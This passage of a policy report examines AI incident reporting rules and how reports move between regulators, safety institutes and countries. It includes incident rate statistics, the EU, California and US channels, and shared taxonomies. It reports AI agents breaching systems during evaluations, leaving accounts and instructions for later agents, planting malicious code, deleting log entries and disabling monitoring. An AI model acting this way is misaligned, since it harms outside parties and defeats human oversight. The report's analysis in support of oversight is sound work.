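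UK AISI also calculated its figure from an evaluation in which it already knew something had gone wrong, so the figure is likely to overstate the rate across all its evaluations. The institute is now auditing its past evaluations. If it searched another 10,000 runs and found no more cases, its rate would fall to about 0.1%.

The incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted, as Anthropic's later figures show. Its first search had missed some transcripts (the logs of test runs) in which Claude had internet access. In these, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other case of similar or worse severity. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, compared with one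 in 23,500 in the first review. The rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 because the company had added records of many other activities, a large number of which had nothing to do with hacking.

Even within UK AISI's test, the 8.2% figure is less precise than it looks. If the 122 runs had been independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.5% to 14%. But one bad run could lead to others, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and later agents found and used them.

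Comparing models within the same test is fairer. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were problem runs (21%), compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). Both models faced the same two ranges, although the misconfigured tasks and leftover accounts may not have affected them equally. Anthropic's simulated exercise comes closer to a proper comparison because it deliberately put several models in the same situation.

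### What an incident report leaves out

To learn from someone else's incident, an institute needs to know the model version, which safeguards were on, what the agent did step by step, and how many similar runs caused no problems. California's form has four items, which Counsel Stack reproduces from the statute, and none of them requires this information, though a developer might include some of it in its short description of the event.

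Each omission can change how readers understand the incident. If a report named only "Mythos", readers would not know whether the model was Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, which differ greatly. Without a list of the active safeguards, they could not tell whether ordinary users face the same danger. Anthropic checked this for its three main incidents and found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and the filters in its coding tool would have blocked two.

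Logs are the most important record of an incident. In one of Anthropic's breaches, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. A short report would make this ending look fairly reassuring. Because Anthropic had the full log, it could restart the model from several points in the run, and in most of these repetitions the model continued attacking. The company now thinks the model may have stopped by luck.

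Reports under the EU's Code of Practice should be more useful, since they must include the chain of events and the root cause. But the Code still doesn't clearly require a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. More broadly, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) identifies a lack of robust monitoring procedures and reporting templates. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents.

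### What regulators and institutes learn without an incident

Regulators receive some information even when nothing has gone wrong. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal risk assessments. According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries and narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm. These changes reduced what developers must report after an event and what the public can learn about risks beforehand. The summaries contain the developer's own conclusions, which Cal OES can hardly check without the underlying test results.

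In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice send the AI Office a model report before release, describing the model's systemic risks and the measures taken against them. If an incident follows, the office can compare what happened with what the developer expected. Providers must also monitor their models after release. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that neither the AI Act nor the Code specifies how providers should analyse the data they collect, so two providers could follow the rules and produce results that can't be compared.

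Voluntary access often goes deeper than either. Developers let UK AISI switch off filters that ordinary users cannot. Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its report when METR reviewed its assessment of whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, according to METR (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI over a total of six days for the Hugging Face investigation. METR's agreement with Anthropic about the company's four incidents is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information.

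Voluntary access is weak because it lets the developer set the terms, as OpenAI did when it kept its own safeguards and security failures out of the Hugging Face investigation. A government that depends on companies' goodwill for access may also find it hard to criticise them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that only the UK and the United States had access to models before release, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He said the government would consider making pre-release tests compulsory if necessary.

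The bodies that receive this information also have different jobs, which affects what they look for:

- UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until it changed its name to reflect a focus on security. It concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks, so a biased hiring tool that might cause a serious incident under EU law is not an obvious subject for its tests.
- CAISSI tests advanced models too, but it belongs to a standards agency. It can use a near miss to improve technical guidance even if no law treats the event as an incident.
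- The EU AI Office is both a regulator and an evaluator. The AI Act lets it test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can also fine the provider.

A company cannot simply refuse the AI Office access, but the office's double role creates the same conflict between learning and accountability that Wei and Heim found in other industries. UK AISI and CAISI avoid most of it, though a developer might still worry that an institute would pass its findings to a regulator.

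### Counting incidents from public sources

Governments and researchers use public databases to learn about events that nobody reports to them. Editors at the AI Incident Database group news stories about the same event into one entry. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software for this, so it can process far more stories with less human judgement.

The best-known annual counts come from Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database. The counts were 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a rise of about 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* treats these counts as severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents.

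The incident count can rise without AI becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the count depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how much of the harm gets reported. If use doubled and harm per use fell by a fifth, the count would rise by 60% even though AI had become safer. If use and harm stayed the same but the share of cases that reached the news rose from 20% to 31%, the count would rise by 55%, almost exactly as it did in 2025.

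According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that secretly work against their users' wishes, databases are also likely to miss technical failures that kill nobody, because journalists prefer stories that are new, emotional or tragic. The agent that deleted a log entry in the earlier example would probably not make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, found that its three source databases rely mainly on English-language reporting. They are also more likely to include sudden events than slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot.

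Definitions can also distort trends. The OECD's monitor is now also called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and its monthly totals can include potential dangers as well as actual harm. A total that includes hazards would be higher than an older count of harm alone, even if neither had become more common.

It is also unclear what counts as one event. Irregular, the company that built the faulty tests behind Anthropic's breaches, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that several developers disclosed the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. OpenAI has described one such case, in which its model got into an outside website. But Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. A database could reasonably record all this as one failure, one entry per developer or one per victim.

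Bengio and colleagues find that most evidence about harm from AI-generated fakes comes from incident databases, and that there is little systematic measurement of it. Some fraud may go unreported because victims are embarrassed. They also write that the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well developers' safety practices work.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to get more out of imperfect data, starting with a narrow question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For example, they ask in how many conversations each year Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them.

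The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth. There are four possible results:

- "Escalating" means that harm per use is rising and use is not falling.
- "Mitigating" means that use is rising but harm per use is not.
- "Concentrating" means that fewer people are exposed but harm per use is not falling.
- "Receding" means that harm per use is falling and use is not rising.

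If recorded harm rose by 55% while use doubled, harm per use would have fallen by about 22%, and the trend would be mitigating. The analyst should give no estimate if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

The chatbot example shows why this caution is necessary. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries covered many conversations, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. As a result, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of that increase probably came from OpenAI and others releasing information about harm on a large scale, so it is weak evidence of how fast the harm itself grew.

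Comparing growth rates removes a bias only if the bias stays the same from one period to the next. For AI agents, the bias clearly changed in 2026. Anthropic began searching its old test runs only after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and found the January breach at least six months after it happened. If a database shows a surge in agent incidents that year, part of the surge will be due to companies starting to look for them.

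## How reports pass between regulators, institutes and countries

Reports to regulators could fill some of the gaps in the institutes' evidence, but few of these reports can reach an institute, especially one abroad. The EU's AI Act allows authorities to share confidential information with foreign regulators, but most safety institutes are not regulators. California may pass reports to the federal government, but its law mentions no foreign recipient. The US government is asking for reports that no federal AI law yet requires. The international network of institutes exchanges test methods rather than information about incidents.

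| Channel | What enters | Mandatory? | Where it may go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Yes | Other EU authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | Yes | Incident reports may go to the Legislature, the Governor, state agencies and the federal government |
| CAISSI and the NSA's centre | Control incidents and near misses | No | Unclear |
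| Institute network | Evaluation methods | No | The network publishes joint documents |
| UK–US institute agreement | Test results and views on risk | No | Whatever both sides agree |
| US–China channel | Serious incidents with a country's own models | Still in development | Unclear |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | No | Other member companies |

### From a provider to the AI Office and beyond

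A national authority that receives a report of a serious incident involving a high-risk system must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not the authority has acted on the report. If the incident infringes fundamental rights, the authority must also tell the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission. The Act does not as clearly require the AI Office to tell national authorities about the reports it receives on general-purpose models. A national authority could therefore be investigating a faulty hiring tool without knowing that the AI Office already had a report about the model the tool uses.

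Everyone who applies the Act must follow its confidentiality rule, Article 78, which protects trade secrets, source code, investigations, national security and classified information. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it once it has served the purpose they obtained it for. An authority that wanted to keep detailed logs for ten years to study trends would have to argue that studying trends was one of the purposes it obtained them for.

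Article 78 leaves EU authorities free to exchange information with one another and to issue warnings across borders. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information, where necessary, with "regulatory authorities" in countries outside the EU that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with them. The Commission does not appear to have announced such an arrangement for AI incidents. Even if it made one with Britain, UK AISI would not fit the term "regulatory authorities" well, because it does not regulate anybody. A British regulator would fit better, and could consult UK AISI if the arrangement allowed it.

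The rule protects only the confidential details of an event, so the AI Office could tell UK AISI in general terms that agents had found a way out of a common type of sandbox, without naming the developer or forwarding its report.

Information can enter the EU system more easily than it can leave. The Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission can demand documents from the provider or evaluate the model. The panel can act before any harm occurs or a company files a report, and it can use information it has gathered itself. A test result published by UK AISI could therefore prompt an alert, although UK AISI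 has no role under the Act.

### California's reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so journalists and rival companies cannot use that law to obtain them. The exemption also covers developers' summaries of risk from internal use of their models and reports by employees who raise safety concerns.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. They are not required to send any reports, so CAISI would receive one only if a California official chose to forward it.

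The same permission does not mention the summaries of internal-use risk, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. These summaries are the documents least likely to leave Cal OES, but an institute would probably learn more from them than from a four-item incident report, since they describe risks before anyone is hurt.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Keeping companies anonymous will be difficult because only a handful train frontier models. If the report described one incident involving a coding agent, many readers could guess which company made the agent, so Cal OES may have to be vague. The first report may contain very little, since none of the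 year's known agent breakouts clearly met the state's threshold. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how incident information is sorted among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

SB 53 also lets Cal OES recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer could then tell Cal OES that it will follow the federal standard instead. Failing to meet that standard would violate California's law, so a voluntary federal document could become enforceable against a developer that opted in.

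This would spare developers from reporting twice, but it could leave California worse informed, because the federal standard need not require reports to the state. The October key practices are unlikely to qualify by themselves. They cover harmless escapes that SB 53 does not cover, but they miss some incidents that it does. If a person stole a model's weights and caused a death, that would be a critical safety incident in California but not a control incident under the federal definition.

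### Federal channels in the United States

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. The last three deal with affected parties, the government and the public. According to the National Law Review, organisations should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach someone else, and should share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. This practice is meant to prevent delays like the month OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.

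Under the guidance, organisations should then meet any legal duty to report to CISA or the police, and only afterwards send voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just on which systems it entered. An evaluator could learn much more from such a report than from California's short form.

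For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. A rule that has been awaiting White House approval since 1 October would require critical infrastructure organisations to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Whether the rule would cover a given AI developer depends on the final text, which CISA was supposed to finish by October 2025.

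The White House's demands go beyond the guidance. On 4 October, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first "action" followed Anthropic's visa applications. On 9 October, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

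The warning is political pressure more than law. The task force advises the president and cannot create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one. Its head, Jay Clayton, also the director of national intelligence, said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). This implies that reporting was not yet mandatory. A company that ignored the demand might still face an investigation under other laws or lose the administration's goodwill.

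The task force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due around 1 February 2027 if the period began the day he created it. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, in charge of designing the reporting process. On 12 November Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

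No binding rule had followed by early December. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary safety accord. The dates they set concerned external auditors, board committees and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

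Which agency would receive the reports and what they would cover are also unsettled. CAISSI and the NSA's centre want reports of cases in which an agent exceeds its limits. Hoefer notes that the task force is also interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force might therefore expect reports of prompt injection, which the guidance does not count as a control incident.

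NIST could help organisations share incident information. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) names this as an area for future work, and NIST plans to create a community of organisations that exchange lessons from incidents. Its road map sets no deadlines for this work, according to MeriTalk.

### The network of institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) sounds like the body most suited to passing incident reports between countries. Governments founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026). China is not a member.

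The network took its new name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a focus on the science of evaluation, and the network's later work fits that description. In July 2026 it published NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance on choosing evaluations and running them automatically. This guidance can make institutes' results easier to compare, but it doesn't give them access to incident reports.

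Members also have different reasons for taking part. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI (now CAISSI) would use the network to advocate for US interests as well as for rigorous measurement. A member that wants to protect a major domestic AI company might be reluctant to tell the nine other members about that company's failures.

In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international organisation that would set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually become public, according to the news agency Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days earlier, Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Her statement addressed how Europe should regulate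 developers, but not how an institute in Japan or Kenya would learn that an AI system had escaped.

### Britain's access to American models

Agreements between two institutes can go further than the network. In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum that committed their institutes to share information about models' capabilities and risks, run joint tests and exchange staff. The institutes later jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. However, the memorandum is not a treaty, and neither institute can use it to force a developer or the other government to hand anything over.

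*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted US authorities to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before UK AISI tested them, explaining that the two were "American companies". Anthropic did not share its latest Mythos model with UK AISI and did not tell the institute why, according to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

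The administration reversed its position within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reported that by 12 October American developers could again give Britain early access. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Narayan, told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

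The dispute was about access to models, but losing that access can also mean losing incident reports. UK AISI discovered the fake identities and malicious code in its July test because it had access to Mythos 5.

### The US–China incident channel

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for incidents. The White House called these "SI incidents" and China's State Council called them "AI incidents", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

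In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel was meant for each country to promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the news agency Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). On 12 November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described it as a proposal in development. Trump and Xi met again in China later that month. Bessent said they agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included that agreement.

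Neither government has publicly defined "serious". China's rules on generative AI focus on illegal content, while the US guidance focuses on agents that exceed their limits, so their officials could disagree about which events belong in the channel. A narrow definition may suit the channel's purpose. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a state attack, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. The two governments would need a trusted contact and a fast decision more than a root-cause analysis.

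That also limits what an institute could learn from it. A message such as "this was ours, and we have shut it down" may calm a crisis without explaining how the agent got out. Each government also has a reason to stay silent about an incident the other has not noticed, because a notification would reveal a weakness to its main rival.

### Sharing among companies and with the public

Developers have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. If one company discovers a jailbreak that works on several models, it can warn the others before criminals use it.

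Companies may be more open with one another than with a regulator, because another company cannot fine them. But they also compete, and can withhold information that would embarrass them or help a rival. The Forum is not a public authority, so exchanges between its members do not count as reports under the EU's or California's rules, and an institute would see them only if members agreed.

An institute that receives no incident reports directly must wait for the developer to publish. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. Manifold Security compiled the ledger, which excludes incidents that stayed secret, and has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI security. Half of the incidents became public 70 days or more after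 the first action. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Not knowing the version makes it much harder for an institute to reproduce an incident.

### What stops a report from travelling

To protect trade secrets, companies withhold details of an event more often than they withhold the whole event. A developer can say that an agent escaped without revealing how it trained the model. But an institute that wants to reproduce the escape needs the agent's standing instructions, its tools and the design of its safeguards, which would also be useful to competitors. Logs can also contain customers' data and passwords. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop pointed out the tension between keeping such records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. Removing names and passwords solves part of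 the problem, but someone at the company must decide what else to remove, and may remove too much.

A company's consent is not enough to allow classified information to be shared. A developer's report does not become classified just because the NSA receives it, but the NSA's analysis might, for example if it revealed that a foreign intelligence service was exploiting the same weakness. CAISSI could not send that analysis to the whole institute network. It might reach Britain, which already exchanges intelligence with the United States, but officials normally need the originating agency's permission to pass it on. UK AISI could then know about a flaw in a widely used sandbox and be unable to warn its counterpart in Japan.

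Agencies can reduce this problem by writing a second version for wider use. Cybersecurity agencies already label documents to show how widely recipients may share them. The October guidance carries the label TLP:CLEAR, which allows unrestricted sharing. A two-page TLP:CLEAR warning that described the flaw but not the spying could go to every institute on the day CAISSI finished it.

Fear of liability discourages companies from writing candid reports. The National Law Review notes that the federal guidance does not address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. The publication advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That may protect the company, but it also gives the lawyer a say in what engineers write down.

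The US government has made this fear worse by asking for candour while preparing for enforcement. Clayton told an interviewer that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, a Justice Department task force that coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI is also the department's main contact for the White House group. Ferguson, whose FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, sits on that group. A company has no obvious assurance that a report to Michael's new process would not reach the task force or Ferguson.

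US officials recommended in November that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report them, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg. CNA's account of the same meeting describes options to protect critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, but does not extend the idea to AI developers. The difference matters because a bank that reports an attack is usually the victim, while a developer that reports an attack by its own agent may be admitting that it caused one. A 2015 law that gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyber threats was also due to expire in December.

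A safety institute that relies on voluntary access can lose it by sharing too freely. Developers show UK AISI unreleased models partly because it cannot fine them. If UK AISI forwarded an embarrassing finding to the AI Office, the developer might stop cooperating, and UK AISI would no longer see that developer's later models. An institute may therefore keep quiet about one incident so that it can learn about later ones. That choice can be defensible, but the people at risk from the first incident have no say in it.

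Authorities could not pass on an event that nobody had reported, even if lawmakers removed every other barrier. The laws do not share a trigger for reporting, and neither do the agencies behind the federal guidance. Under the guidance, a control incident may or may not affect an outside party. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disables its monitoring inside a sealed test would meet the guidance's definition, but a developer that had read only the announcement might not report it.

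### A theft that only the EU must hear about

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that a privately owned American developer has already released. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It discovers the theft before the thief has hurt anybody, and no personal data is involved.

The Code requires a report of the theft to the AI Office, but SB 53 does not require one because the theft has hurt nobody. The theft is also not a control incident, since a human carried it out. UK AISI would still badly want to know about it, because the thief can run the model without the developer's filters. UK AISI may already have measured how well the model attacks computer networks with those filters off.

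| Route to UK AISI | Is it lawful? | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office forwards the full report | Probably not at present | Article 78: no known arrangement with Britain, and UK AISI is not a regulator |
| The AI Office sends a general warning | Yes, without confidential details | The warning may be too vague to use, or so specific that it identifies the developer |
| The AI Office raises the theft in the institute network | Yes, within the same limits | The network discusses evaluation methods, not live incidents |
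| The developer tells UK AISI directly | Usually yes | No duty to do so; lawyers may advise silence, or police may ask for it |
| The developer tells CAISSI, which tells UK AISI | Probably, if the developer consents and nothing is classified | Both steps are voluntary |
| The developer publishes an account | Usually yes | It may take months and omit the model's version |

The AI Office could not avoid the confidentiality rule in Article 78 of the EU AI Act by sending the report to France, a member of the institute network, and asking it to pass the report to Britain. French authorities applying the Act must follow the same rule. Britain could not get a report from California either, because the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has none to forward.

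The developer is therefore the only party that can quickly give UK AISI a useful account. It can usually do so on the day it discovers the theft, because reporting to one authority does not stop a company from telling others. Whether it tells UK AISI will depend on its relationship with the institute and on its lawyers' view of the risk.

In its report to the AI Office, the developer could also consent to the office sharing specified details with UK AISI. Much of Article 78 protects the company's own secrets, so consent would remove a large part of the obstacle. Consent would not allow the office to share information that the EU or a member state had classified, or that could damage a criminal investigation into the theft.

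## Shared taxonomies and reporting formats

An institute that obtains an incident report still has to compare it with its own records. If one authority files an event as a malfunction and another files it as a cybersecurity breach, they could exchange all their records without noticing that they share a problem. A common format could prevent this without requiring either authority to change its reporting threshold.

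Regulators and safety institutes that define AI incidents differently can still compare reports if each report records the facts, such as what the model did and who was hurt, separately from the legal conclusion. Similarly, if traffic police in two countries with different speed limits write down how fast each car was going, a researcher can apply one country's limit to the other's records. The researcher couldn't do this if one force wrote only "speeding" and the other only "dangerous driving".

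A common format cannot recover events that nobody recorded. If police in one country record only cars travelling above 100 km/h and police in another record only those above 120, researchers can compare the two countries only above 120. Reporting rules for AI overlap even less because they use different criteria, rather than different thresholds on the same scale. The EU's definition depends on harm and the US federal one on whether an agent exceeded its limits, so an event would appear in both systems only if it caused harm and involved an agent exceeding its limits.

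### The OECD's common reporting framework

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the most detailed international format, with 29 fields, called criteria, in eight groups. Anyone can submit a report, including officials, the developer's employees, users and people affected by the incident.

| Group | Candidate fields | Fields kept | Examples |
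|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title, date, country, name and version of the system |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity, type of harm, number of people affected |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Affected groups, effects on human rights |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Whether training data played a part |
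| AI model | 15 | 3 | Whether the model, or several AI systems interacting, played a part |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | The system's task and its level of autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident |

Only seven fields are mandatory: the title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the developer and the model version are all optional, which is surprising for a format that should connect records. If a patient and a hospital both report that a chatbot recommended the wrong dose, and neither gives a date or names the product, an analyst cannot tell whether there was one error or two. These fields are probably optional because members of the public often don't know such details, and a long list of compulsory questions would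 put them off. Perset and colleagues expect other bodies to make more fields mandatory where it suits them.

The severity field, more than any other, allows events to be recorded whether or not they meet a legal reporting threshold. Submitters choose from the OECD's scale, which runs from hazard to disaster, so the same form can hold a serious incident under EU law and an event that no law covers. A regulator that cares only about serious incidents can filter out the rest. But because the OECD counts near misses as hazards, a self-driving car that stops a metre from a child would get the same label as a car that has a known braking fault but has never been driven.

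Submitters can choose one or more of six categories to describe how the AI was linked to the event. Three are direct: the system caused the incident, contributed to it, or failed to act, as when fraud-detection software misses suspicious payments. The other three are indirect: people relied too much on the system or misused it, a person made an error, or the system worked as intended but broke the law.

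To build the framework, OECD staff collected 88 possible fields from the AI Incident Database and three of the OECD's own resources: its classification of AI systems, its portal on product recalls and its AI Incidents Monitor. They kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the four sources, then added 19 that they thought filled important gaps. Policymakers and AI experts also gave feedback, according to the OECD.

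This method makes existing records easy to convert but carries over the gaps in the older schemes. All 29 fields came from the list of 88, and none records which safeguards were on or how many similar runs caused no problem. The selection kept the smallest share of technical fields, with four of the 25 on data and models retained. The framework's age partly explains this, since the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD, approved it in December 2024, before the agent incidents of 2026.

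It is unclear how many authorities use the framework. Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test it, and planned to let the public submit reports to the AI Incidents Monitor in the same format. The OECD's policy catalogue entry, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, lists the framework as active and non-binding. California's form differs greatly from the OECD's, as the four items in SB 53 clearly include only one of the OECD's seven mandatory fields, the description.

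### Classifying harms, failures and risks

The OECD's fields describe an event. Other schemes classify the harm it caused, the reason for the failure, or risks that have not yet materialized.

Editors of the AI Incident Database first decide whether a case belongs there, accepting both harms and "near harms". They then annotate it in more detail using two schemes, which Perset and colleagues describe in an annex. CSETv1, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, classifies harms. Its 70 criteria cover the type of harm, the people and organisations involved, the sector and the location. Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) has 18 criteria, which cover what the system was for, what technology it used and why it failed.

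If a driverless car hits a cyclist at dusk, a CSETv1 record would show a physical injury on a public road. A GMF record might show that image recognition failed because the training data included too few pictures taken in poor light. A road-safety agency would search the CSETv1 records for other transport injuries, while an engineer would search the GMF records for the same failure in other settings, such as hospitals or warehouses. Answering both questions would require records from both schemes.

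The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies risks that its researchers extracted from published papers and frameworks. Its causal taxonomy sorts each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after release. Its domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject, such as privacy or misinformation. One domain covers failures and limitations of AI systems, which includes misalignment, dangerous capabilities and multi-agent risks, according to slides from NIST's May 2026 workshop.

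The number of entries in such a repository does not show how often harm occurs. If ten papers warn that AI could help criminals make explosives, the repository may hold ten entries even if no criminal has used AI this way. But a risk taxonomy would be useful if incident databases adopted the same headings, because researchers could then compare experts' expectations with the incidents that occurred. The NIST slides, for example, describe a survey in which more than 270 experts considered which risks would cause the most severe harm over the next five years.

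Different reporters also know different things. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose standard components for mandatory reports and want the same components to inform voluntary reports and reports from citizens. A citizen can describe what a chatbot told her but not how its developer trained it. Wei and Heim, drawing on their study of other industries, suggest that AI could have one main reporting system with several formats for different parties. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments, for example, all report harm from pesticides, and each has different information. A short set of shared fields would let analysts match reports across the formats.

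### Whether two coders would agree

A shared field is useful only if different people fill it in the same way. Researchers usually test this by asking two people to code the same cases independently. Perset and colleagues report no such test of the OECD framework, and their descriptions of CSETv1 and GMF include no agreement figures. Regulators should ask for agreement figures before publishing trends from any of these schemes.

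Raw agreement can make a scheme look more reliable than it is. If two coders sort 100 events into hazards and incidents, and each calls 70% of them incidents, they would agree on about 58 events by chance alone (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, counts only agreement beyond chance. If the coders agree on 80 events, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If recorded incidents rose by 10% in a year when the database also changed coders, the new coders might account for the whole rise.

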